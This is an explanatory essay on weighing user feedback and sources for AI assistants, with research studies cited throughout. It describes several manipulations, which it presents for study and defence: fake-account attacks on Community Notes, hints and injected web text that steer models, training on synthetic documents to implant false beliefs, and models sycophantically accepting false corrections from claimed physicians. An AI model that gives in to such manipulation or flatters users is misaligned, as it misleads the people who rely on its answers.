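Suppose raters are right 80% of the time and 10% of answers are wrong. A rater who thinks an answer is wrong should expect a 38% chance that a second rater will call it wrong, while a rater who thinks it is right should expect a 22% chance. If the developer paid only for agreement, either rater should say "right", since the second rater probably will. Peer prediction instead treats a report of "wrong" as a 38% forecast that the second rater will say "wrong", and a report of "right" as a 22% forecast. It then pays one unit minus the squared error of the forecast. An honest rater always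 makes the better forecast, and earns 0.81 units on average if the others are honest too.

But suppose everyone says "right" without reading the answer. The forecast is always 22%, the second rater never says "wrong", and everybody scores 0.95. Nobody gains by being honest alone, because calling an answer wrong would score only 0.85. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing course alone and the reports contain no information. It is a common flaw of the original method. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that honesty is typically not the equilibrium with the highest reward.

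That paper fixes the method for reports with two possible values by choosing the payment formula carefully and changing the method slightly, so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) can't eliminate the uninformative equilibria, but it pays participants nothing in them.

Collusion is harder to remove if all the raters agree to swap "right" and "wrong", because their reports then have the same pattern as honest ones. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that a large class of methods that don't know in advance how common each verdict is can never reward honesty strictly more than this swap. Dawid–Skene can't detect the swap either.

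Researchers have also applied peer prediction to AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict other models' answers. An answer that doesn't change those predictions scores zero.

Like Dawid–Skene, peer prediction needs overlapping ratings, which ordinary users rarely provide. It could work for hired raters, who might otherwise save effort by approving everything. It offers little protection against someone who cares more about spreading a falsehood than about the payment.

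### Agreement between usual opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, selects notes based on who finds them helpful as well as how many people do. Users write short notes about misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach known as bridging. Meta uses a similar algorithm.

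Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the calculation. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the user is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term covers the match between the user's viewpoint and the note's. Each viewpoint is a single number, which usually corresponds to political orientation. A note generally needs an i_n above 0.40.

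On a graph with viewpoint along the bottom and rating up the side, the algorithm in effect draws a line through a note's ratings, and i_n depends on the line's height in the middle. If the left rates the note 1 and the right rates it 0, the line slopes and its middle is fairly low, whereas the line is flat and high if both rate it 1. When only one side supports a note, however enthusiastically, the algorithm attributes most of that support to the match in viewpoint, so three accounts that always vote together count as a single side.

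Colluders can respond by posing as opponents. A user's position comes entirely from past ratings, so accounts under common control can build opposing records and then support the same note. Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's own Community Notes team, tested this in simulations with real ratings. Among notes that scored below the median, 10.7% could pass the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings if the false accounts could take the most extreme positions found among real users. The figure was 7.0% with the range of positions that the simulated accounts actually reached. The estimated cost was about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone plans, because X requires a verified phone number for each account.

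They also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its score. Suppose everyone who has rated it sits at −0.5 on the viewpoint scale and gave it a 1. If someone at −1 then gives it a 0, a line through those ratings reaches 2 at the centre of the scale. The real algorithm dampens such extremes but doesn't remove them.

The simulation covered only the core formula. X also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar voting, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The accounts in this attack would easily meet the four-rating requirement, since they have positions on both sides. The first two safeguards are more useful when someone reuses the same accounts.

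X has since added a defence against this attack. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that it asked users for, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the score based on everyone who chose to rate it. Attackers can't choose which accounts X asks, so if X asked a random 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

It may be easier to suppress good notes than to promote bad ones. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 users. When about 20% of the users voted down every helpful note with one political slant, none of those notes appeared, while notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. As few as 5% of users could be enough if the honest raters were polarised and selective about which notes they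 rated.

The algorithm includes a reliability filter, which removes users whose ratings match the final decision on a note less than two-thirds of the time. It worked well while bad raters were rare. But when about 12% of users voted down every helpful note, even without coordinating, they changed enough decisions that their ratings began to look accurate. The filter stopped removing them, and every note the algorithm published was unhelpful. This is the same failure as with the three colluders, because in both cases the raters help set the standard they are tested against.

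In these simulations, bad raters were common throughout the system. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 accounts, whereas the attack on a single note needed about ten. The simulated raters could also judge how helpful each note was, which real raters can't always do. Even without manipulation, the algorithm's caution about false agreement kept at least 30% of the helpful notes from being published in the realistically sized simulations.

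*Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X tightened its rating thresholds but, since late 2025, has also used a second model to publish notes with fewer ratings. The paper points out that nobody has formally established what bridging guarantees, so such changes are hard to assess without testing them.

Bridging would transfer poorly to most feedback on AI assistants. It too needs users to rate the same responses, and questions such as the correct dose of paracetamol don't divide people into political camps. It also wouldn't prevent flattery, since people on both sides enjoy being flattered.

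X's random sampling is more promising. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, the attacker chose what to vote on and nobody else voted on it. A developer could show some answers to randomly chosen users and compare their verdicts with the unprompted votes. However, a pharmacist who volunteers a correction to a drug dose knows something most randomly chosen users don't. If the two groups disagree, the cause could be an attack or an expert who noticed a mistake, and the developer would have to check the dose to find out which.

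## When does agreement stop counting as confirmation?

Honest users can mislead a developer as badly as colluding ones if they all got their information from the same source. In the earlier example, a complaint from a user who is right 90% of the time raised the probability that the 4 gram paracetamol limit is wrong from 1% to 8.3%. If a second user with the same record checks the limit separately and also objects, the probability rises to 45%, and a third such report raises it to 88%. But if the second and third users copied the first, they would have objected whether or not the limit was wrong. Their reports then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 8.3%.

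A developer who sees only the three complaints can't tell these cases apart. Suppose the developer asks several users to check the limit, and there is a 10% chance that all the others repeat the first user's verdict. The table gives the probability that the limit is wrong if they all object.

| Users who object | All certainly independent | 10% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
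| 2 | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 88% | 41% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 29% |

When copying is possible, ten matching objections can be weaker evidence than three. If ten people are each right 90% of the time and check separately, all ten will be right only 35% of the time, so unanimity suggests that they copied. In this example, unanimity raises the chance of copying from 10% to 77%. If one of the ten had approved instead, that would rule out copying, and the nine objections would make it almost certain that the limit is wrong.

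Independent agreement can be strong evidence even when each source is poor. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of asking two people for a seven-digit number that neither can recall, and getting the same guess from both. If they were guessing blindly, the chance of a match would be one in ten million. But they might both have given a familiar number, such as a taxi company's. If one person in a thousand does this, two strangers will match on the taxi number once in a million tries, ten times as often as by blind luck. The essay defines independence as the absence of any flow of information between the sources. Independence should also require that nothing except the truth makes their answers match, since two people who never spoke to each other could still both give the taxi number.

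### Curveball

American intelligence agencies misjudged how much confirmation they had in the case of Curveball, the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who described mobile factories for biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001, but did not give the Americans direct access to him. In October 2002, the US agencies stated in a joint assessment that Iraq had such factories and attributed this to several sources.

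Having four sources hid how much depended on Curveball, since the other three had each supplied a single report. The Pentagon's human intelligence service had declared one of the three a fabricator that May, but it never withdrew his report, so analysts began using it again in July. Another took back his account in October 2003. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports as fabrications in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion of Iraq.

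Other apparent confirmation also traced back to Curveball. Several foreign services had endorsed his story, but at least one was receiving his reports, so its endorsement was not independent evidence of the factories. After the invasion, US and allied forces found two trailers that the CIA took for mobile factories. Curveball recognised parts in photographs of them as similar to those he had described, but he could not independently confirm his own account. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

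The analysts did ask how plausible the story was, contrary to the account in *From Unreliable Sources*. They found the design technically feasible and thought it logical that Iraq would use mobile factories to evade inspectors. Although false, the story was plausible, so it might well have passed a better plausibility check too.

Confirmation is circular when the support for a claim traces back to the claim itself, to a shared origin, or to the system being confirmed. With user feedback, this can happen when many users learned the same thing from the same place, when a developer grades sources by their claims and those same claims by their sources, or when a system keeps the users who agree with it and counts them as support.

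### Users and models with a shared origin

An assistant with hundreds of millions of users can itself become the shared origin of their beliefs. Suppose it has been telling people, wrongly, that a drug is safe with alcohol. Later, 100 users rate an answer that repeats this. Sixty of them know only what the assistant told them earlier, so they approve. The other 40 have separate knowledge and are right 80% of the time, so 32 object and 8 approve. The developer sees 68 approvals and 32 objections, although those with separate knowledge rejected the answer by four to one.

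A developer might ask several language models for a verdict instead, but models can share mistakes too. Statisticians describe the loss with an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if ρ is 0 but as only one if ρ is 1. The effective number of judges never exceeds 1/ρ, however many a developer adds.

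Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible readings. Even so, the best single model did about as well as the majority vote, or better, on all three sets of sentences. Weighting votes by accuracy or combining them with the Dawid–Skene method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

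More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, on pairs of answers with known labels. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, and their combined votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. A group of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and adding five weaker open models doubled that to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the first three models (91.5% against 93.3%), so developers shouldn't choose judges for independence alone.

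The effective number describes how noisy the average vote is. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right, or mean that a few judges could replace the whole group. It does matter when deciding whether one assistant is better than another. In one of their tests, ten judges (five models with two prompts each) voted on 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers repeated the comparison on thousands of samples. In 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but not when they counted each pair once.

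### When trust and belief support each other

The Pentagon office that distributed Curveball's reports did not try to establish whether he was truthful. It held that analysts' belief in the information validated the source. The analysts trusted him because his reports were detailed and technically accurate. The office and the analysts were therefore both relying on the content of his reports, and nobody had checked him separately.

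Contrary evidence made little difference. Aerial images showed a wall across the path that the mobile units supposedly used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Once they believed in the factories and in Iraqi deception, even failed searches seemed consistent with those beliefs.

A computer can make the same mistake without any motive to defend its beliefs. Suppose a system is 95% confident in an outdated dose limit and expects a new user to be right 67% of the time. A pharmacist objects four times, each time after checking a different reference. The system uses Olsson's model, in which each report changes both its belief and its trust in the user, and it stores only the latest values. The update formulas that von Sydow and colleagues reproduce give these results.

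| Objections so far | Trust in the pharmacist | Confidence in the old limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 52% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 43% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 37% | 91.9% |
| 4 | 31% | 95.2% |

After two objections, the system rates the pharmacist as more often wrong than right. It therefore treats the third objection as evidence for the old limit, and after the fourth it is slightly more confident in that limit than it was at the start, so the pharmacist would have done more good by stopping after two.

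Part of the problem is the updating method. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) explains that a strictly correct Bayesian calculation considers all the reports together, starting from the original trust. In this example, that calculation would lower confidence in the old limit to 79%. But the result always depends on the original trust. A system that began with no idea whether the pharmacist was better or worse than chance would learn nothing from the objections, however many it received.

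The same loop can raise trust in a source that is always wrong. If the system starts with no opinion on a claim and 67% trust in the source, four false reports in a row make it 97% sure of the falsehood and raise its trust to 79%. In Merdes and colleagues' simulations, neither Olsson's model nor Bovens and Hartmann's could detect such a source when the agents started with no information about the claim. When the agents knew beforehand that nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all false, both models gave that knowledge so much weight that the reports had almost no effect.

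Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, studied what happens when many such agents talk to one another. Networks of 30, 60 or 90 agents tried to find out whether a claim was true. Occasionally an agent received a piece of evidence, which was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, and agents who were confident enough told their neighbours what they believed. Some agents judged sources by their own beliefs, while others always assumed that a source was right 66% of the time. Each agent also had a double that saw the same evidence but never communicated, which separated the effects of talking from those of the evidence.

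Judging sources by one's own beliefs made little difference to accuracy, but it made networks more likely to split, with some agents almost certain that the claim was true and others almost certain that it was false. Communication increased splitting even more, and the two together could increase it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Larger networks were more divided but not consistently more accurate. Without communication, agents with fixed trust did not split.

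All the agents treated each message as independent, so they also counted the same evidence repeatedly as it passed around the network. This probably explains some of the division even among agents who never lost trust in anyone. A company that can see all its users' feedback could avoid some of that double counting. But it would still have the pharmacist's problem if it adjusted her record based on what it already believed.

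### A system that keeps the users who agree with it

Suppose a developer trusts users according to how often they agree with the assistant, and the assistant answers 90% of drug questions correctly. Of 100 users, 70 share all of its misconceptions and agree with it every time. The other 30 know the right answer to every question, so they agree 90% of the time. If the developer keeps only users who agree at least 95% of the time, support for the assistant's mistakes rises from 70% to 100% without any new evidence, because everyone who could have corrected those mistakes has been removed.

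In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared human feedback with reward models' scores on a large scale. They used Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. Eight reward models, all ranked highly on the public RewardBench test, scored both answers in each pair. The researchers then counted how many models gave the higher score to the answer the person had chosen.

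| Models that agreed with the person | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the eight reward models on the committee rejected the human choice in just over 25% of pairs, which Yeh and colleagues take as a sign of high unreliability. But this figure can be too high, because reward models learn from people's preferences, or from the judgements of models that did. If the people who labelled their training data liked confident answers, all eight could reject a person's choice of a cautious one. The figure can also be too low, because a reward model trained on Anthropic-HH would have learned to repeat some of that dataset's mistakes.

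All eight models rejected the human choice in 7.1% of pairs, which is too often to be chance. If each model agreed with the person only half the time and voted independently, the figure would be 0.4%. The models clearly have something in common on these pairs, but it could be a correct view of a labelling mistake or a shared bias.

A unanimous rejection is weaker evidence when the models' errors are correlated. Suppose a human label has a 75% chance of being right and each model is right 80% of the time. If eight models independently rejected the label, the chance that it was right would be about 1 in 22,000. If the eight rejections were equivalent to only two independent ones, as in the panels of language models, that chance would be 16%, and a developer who reversed every such label would be wrong about one time in six.

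Better evidence comes from three annotators who judged 40 pairs from each row of the table and could also rate both answers as good or both as bad. They tended to side with the committee. Where their majority contradicted a label that all eight models had rejected, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to a plain mistake in the original label. In one pair, somebody had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a suggestion to ask the dog over one to buy it a bed and some toys. The rest involved differences of taste or standards, or two answers that were both harmful or both useless.

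This supports using the committee to find suspicious labels, though 40 pairs is a small sample. Yeh and colleagues reversed every label that the whole committee had rejected. They also removed harmlessness pairs with low agreement, because both answers were often bad. On 77 of 100 test prompts, a model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data.

However, GPT-4o judged that contest, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the committee. A separate reward model also tended to score the new model's answers higher, but the same may be true of it. The accuracy of predicted choices rose from 72% to 83%, but apparently each model was tested on its own version of the data. Labels edited by a committee of models should be easier for another model to predict, even if some edits were wrong.

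So the 25% measures disagreement, which includes an unknown amount of human error. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck labels that conflict with every model, which would be a better use of the committee than reversing those labels automatically. The recheck adds evidence only if annotators can't see the models' output, because an unsure annotator may copy it.

### What breaks the circle, and at what cost

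Anchors, or items with known right answers, can deal with all three kinds of circularity. They reveal shared mistakes, and they let a developer grade users on something other than agreement. They don't have to be perfect. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed between 1% and 10% of their trusted labels, the measured correlation between the ten judges' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. An error that the anchors shared with the models would be more serious, because it would make the models' mistakes look like correct answers.

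The choice of anchors matters more than their number. If an assistant is wrong about 2% of doses, 500 randomly chosen anchors will include about ten of its mistakes. A pharmacist who knows better can be distinguished from a user who repeats the assistant's answers only on those ten. At ten minutes of expert time per anchor, the developer would pay for about 83 hours of work. It would be cheaper to concentrate on doses that a regulator has recently changed. No expert can supply the right answer on matters of taste, and choosing anchors for disputed facts means taking a side.

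Later outcomes can replace expert judgement when they are clear. Code is the easiest case, because a developer can run it. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test, whose makers can compare its results with who turns out to be pregnant. They note that this requires repeated, observable events, so it can't establish how reliable witnesses are about a single past event, such as who killed President Kennedy.

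The assistant may also go on giving the wrong answer while it waits for an outcome. With medicines, the outcome may be an injury that the check was supposed to prevent, and a user who takes too much and feels fine is weak evidence that the dose is safe. Somebody also has to interpret the outcome. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that nobody directly sees a pregnancy, only a growing belly and later a baby, so certainty about an outcome always rests on some further belief. In practice the check has to stop somewhere, preferably at something that the assistant and its users did not produce.

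Records of where a report came from help a developer decide how many times to count it. *From Unreliable Sources* recommends tracing each report back through everyone who passed it on. For feedback, the record could include any document the user relied on and whether the assistant had already given that user its answer. Asking the user "How do you know?" is often enough to find this out. If three users cite the same leaflet, the developer can count their reports as one and read the leaflet. If the pharmacist cites new guidance, the developer can check it without deciding how far to trust her.

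Tracing also has to work forwards, from a source to every conclusion that relied on it. The agencies knew that one of the sources who supposedly corroborated Curveball was a fabricator, but some assessments that used his report didn't take this into account. Records that allow such tracing take up storage and reduce privacy, and a company can't build them if it has separated feedback from the users who gave it. They also miss whatever people learned offline or don't remember learning. Even a complete record of how a report spread can't establish that the original was true.

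Checking a claim without seeing who made it keeps the source's track record from counting twice, but it also hides useful context. For example, a vague complaint may make sense only when the checker knows it comes from a hospital pharmacist.

Hiding the name also does little if the checker shares the outdated knowledge that produced the assistant's answer. The checker needs an outside source, such as a current drug reference, and should not see the assistant's first answer. Even with these safeguards, Curveball might have been believed, because his story was technically sound. The wall in the aerial images was outside evidence, but it could help only if someone was willing to count it against him.

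Sometimes none of these methods is available. Suppose ten users insist that a long-dead politician said something in a private meeting that left no record. The developer can't test the users on similar questions with known answers, wait for an outcome or look up the remark, and the users may not remember where they heard it. If the ten reports have separate origins, counting them as one discards evidence. But if all ten users heard the story from the assistant, counting their reports separately would increase the assistant's confidence in a claim it had started itself. Until someone finds a second origin, it is safer to count one report and have the assistant say that the story is unconfirmed.

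## Should a deployed assistant weigh who is speaking?

A developer can spend days checking a complaint before training on it, but an assistant in conversation has to reply at once, often knowing nothing about the user beyond what they have typed. The user may insist that a dose is wrong, claim to be a doctor, or ask the assistant to remember a fact. Taking the speaker into account only helps if models can use information about sources sensibly, and many still do this badly.

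### How models respond to a source's stated accuracy

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested three small reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, each followed by a hint saying that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured a particular answer. Each model got 800 questions, and the suggested answers were chosen regardless of whether they were correct. The models answered every question hundreds of times with and without the hint, to measure how much it changed the odds of their choosing the suggested answer. On average, a dog's hint multiplied those odds by about 11 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 8 for Gemma 4 E2B. A friend's hint had nearly the same effect as a dog's, while a professor's multiplied the odds by about 47 for Qwen and 31 for Gemma.

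The multiplier was about the same whether the model had started out at 10% or 90% on the suggested answer. Bayes' rule also multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, the likelihood ratio, so the responses had roughly the right form. To see whether the factor had the right size, the researchers told Qwen and Gemma that the hint came from a predictor that is correct with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The correct factor is then

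$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its factor is 1. If a predictor is never right, any answer it gives can be ruled out, so its factor is 0. The table compares these factors with the average factors implied by the models' answers.

| Stated accuracy | Correct factor | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
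| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 75% | 9 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54 | 6.8 |

Without a hint, each model chose the answer the hint would have suggested 49% of the time. When a predictor that was never right suggested that answer, Qwen chose it 79% of the time and Gemma 73%. Qwen gave nearly the correct weight to a predictor with a stated accuracy of 95%, but probably only because a model that gives bad sources too much weight has to match the correct weight at some level of accuracy. Gemma hardly reacted to the stated accuracy, so it gave a useless source too much weight and an excellent one too little.

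Both models could move away from an answer when the wording was blunt enough. Telling them that a professor thought the answer was *not* X cut the odds of X by a factor of about 22 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemma. But attributing a suggestion to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still raised the odds of the suggested answer by about half. In some of the written reasoning, the models took the malicious suggestion as an instruction. When hints appeared in a mock web excerpt, warning the model that the excerpt was untrusted and should not be relied on weakened them, but they still multiplied the odds by between 2.7 and 7.8.

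Guo and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for following hints during training could produce this behaviour. When they rewarded a tiny model equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, it learned to follow both. User ratings that teach a model to flatter might provide a similar reward, but nobody has traced the behaviour of Qwen or Gemma to them.

These models have only two to four billion parameters. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested larger models on questions each had first answered correctly. The researchers then told each model that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option, and counted how often the model switched to it.

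| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching isn't always a mistake, since the model could not check whether the source was wrong this time. On a question with ten options, a source that is right 90% of the time is 81 times as likely to name an option when that option is correct as when a particular other option is. A model that gave its own answer a 70% chance and the named one 3% should therefore switch. If the source is right half the time, the factor is 9 and the model should keep its answer. So a sensible model would switch rarely in the first two columns and often in the third. Gemma comes closest to this pattern, Claude shows it more weakly, and GPT-5.4 barely reacts. Qwen follows a source that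 is usually wrong as readily as one that is nearly always right. All four had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, which may have made their responses cruder than in a normal chat.

Sources in real life don't come with a reliability percentage. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a real news outlet gave a different figure, and measured how far they changed their answers. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability rating and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models did no better at favouring reliable outlets. Some of this indifference to reliability may be reasonable, because an outlet's general reputation says little about whether it has the right figure for Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984.

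The models had some information about the outlets. When the researchers asked them to rate each outlet before answering, the models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones and at 0.46 with how far their answers then moved. An assistant may therefore weigh sources better if it is instructed to assess them first.

Models also do fairly well when they are given a source's record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gave six models 20 weeks of river forecasts by two villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other 10. All six gave a new forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster, by 16 to 41 points out of 100. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the right gap would be about 40.

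An assistant would need more than a perfect estimate of a source's reliability to decide when to defer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that the more competent a model is on a question, the more reliable a source must be to be worth following. None of their nine models did best with a policy that considered only the source. The loss from such a policy could be modest, though. With a source that was right 80% of the time and whose mistakes were near misses, always listening lost at most 9.5 percentage points of accuracy, whereas never listening lost 18 to 35. If users were like this source, an assistant that listened to all of them would do better than one that ignored them.

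### What happened to models that learn whom to trust

Before these tests, some evidence suggested that training could unintentionally teach models which sources to rely on. In 2023, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about them (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2024). The training text also included statements saying who each alias stood for, marked with one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

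In a second round, the model was trained only on new statements, with no questions to test them against. The new statements were equally accurate under both tags, but the model later answered questions better about people whose statements had carried the reliable tag. It had learned more from the source with the better record, which the researchers call implicit meta-learning. The difference was small but grew with model size. The model didn't follow this pattern when asked directly whom an alias stood for, and did best on statements with a third tag it had never seen. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the main effect occurs because the model infers how reliable a source is to account for the rest of its training data, and applies the same idea to other hidden facts that a model can work out from training.

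Later work casts doubt on whether this protects a model from false text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, fictional ones or none. The researchers then added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make the model accept something false. This weakened the effect only for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity. When asked, the model could tell from the notice that the documents were false, but it still learned their contents.

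These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. The model could learn what the random tags meant because they had a track record within the training data, but nothing in the 40,000 documents rewarded it for heeding the notice.

Research on initial training suggests something similar. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learn more efficiently if each document starts with its web address, mainly because this groups documents from the same source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up learning but that a quality score made no noticeable difference. Neither result concerns whether models reject falsehoods. Still, a developer who trained on a user's false correction labeled "unreliable source" would have little reason to expect the label to keep the model from learning the error, so it is safer to leave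 the correction out.

### "As a doctor, I can tell you"

Users can also state their own credentials. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 500 medical questions. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user contradicted it with a false claim. The models gave in 5.1% of the time to a layperson, 5.8% to a nurse, 8.2% to a medical student and 9.0% to a physician. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in to a physician were 2.62 times the odds of giving in to a layperson. The models differed widely, with GPT-OSS-120B giving in to physicians 0.5% of the time and a version of DeepSeek-R1 21% of the time.

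There is no obvious reason for a medical student to get more deference than a nurse. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found a more sensible order in three small models, where the same wrong hint caused more errors as the claimed rank rose from first-year student to board-certified physician.

Ping and colleagues tested only false claims, so their study can't show whether the extra deference is excessive. A model that defers to doctors will accept more of their mistakes and also more of their valid corrections. Ravikiran and Vohra tested both cases. Their four models together answered 49.9% of questions correctly when an irrelevant sentence was added, 84.9% when the added sentence said that an expert had chosen the right option, and 30.0% when it said that an expert had chosen a wrong one. Deferring therefore gains 35 points when the expert is right and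 loses 20 when the expert is wrong. It raises accuracy overall if the "experts" are right more than about 36% of the time, which genuine experts should manage easily in their own field.

People who say they are experts may not be, and the more an assistant rewards the claim, the less reliable it becomes. Suppose that among 1,000 users who dispute a dose, 15 truthfully say they are clinicians and five falsely say so. Three-quarters of those claims are true. If word spreads that the claim makes the assistant give way, and the number of false claims rises to 45, only a quarter are true.

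Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic's constitution asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. The constitution allows more latitude on questions about maximum medication doses if Claude has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but warns that people also pose as professionals to get around safeguards. A business that deploys Claude can tell it to trust what users say about their occupation. Unverified requests to be more careful need less scrutiny than requests to be less careful. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise gives a user who claims to be an app's developer no more authority than any other user.

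These rules mostly concern what an assistant should be willing to discuss, not what it should accept as true. A claimed profession helps in deciding what to discuss even when it is unverified, because a doctor probably wants more technical detail, and a layperson who gets it by lying is often no worse off. It matters much less in deciding what is true. The safe limit for paracetamol doesn't depend on who is asking, and a drug reference is better evidence than a stranger's job title. In the experiment by Ping and colleagues, withholding the verified answer from the model multiplied the odds of giving in after a challenge by 2.3, nearly as much as the claim to be a physician did. A user's position counts for more when no reference exists, such as when a technician describes what a machine in front of them is doing.

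### Should the assistant keep a record on each user?

When a developer can't verify users' claims, it could judge users by their past corrections instead. The argument for this is that some users know more than others. A pharmacist who has been right about medicines nine times in ten deserves to have corrections considered sooner than someone who has been wrong nine times in ten. The developer also has a duty to everyone else, since a false correction that enters training can reach millions of people. A record of each user's corrections would help to stop false ones, particularly from people who keep making them.

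Weighing who is speaking is hard in practice because most users will never have much of a record. If someone corrects the assistant on medicines five times a year and the developer can check one correction in five, it would take 50 years to collect 50 checked claims. Until then the user remains close to an F, the grade for a source whose reliability nobody can judge. Records would mostly describe the few people who complain constantly, and they may be unusual in other ways.

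Even a poor record of a user's accuracy requires surveillance, because the developer would have to keep medical conversations linked to an account for years. The record would also reveal more than accuracy, since a run of correct answers about chemotherapy suggests that the user is an oncologist or has cancer. Checking licences would establish who is a pharmacist much faster, but it would mean collecting identity documents and ending anonymity for people who may have good reasons to want it.

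Another objection is that grading speakers can be unfair. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. One of her examples is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury refuses to believe. A low grade based on an accurate record of a user's errors is not an injustice in this sense. But a system that has checked few of a user's claims may rely on whatever else predicts accuracy, such as spelling, dialect or claimed occupation. A nurse who writes in a second language could then be graded down because of other people's mistakes.

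Models are already somewhat sensitive to whether a speaker fits the expected role. Guan had models rate meaningless statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. When the statements used the vocabulary of physics instead of spirituality, the spiritual leader's rating fell by between 0.4 and 4.6 points on a seven-point scale, although the statements were equally meaningless. In the village experiment, five of the six models also gave the better forecaster less credit on natural causes if he said that a river spirit had told him the forecasts, even though his record was the same. One could defend this discount, since crediting a spirit may reveal something about how a person reasons about causes, but it shows that a model can easily mark someone down for reasons other than error.

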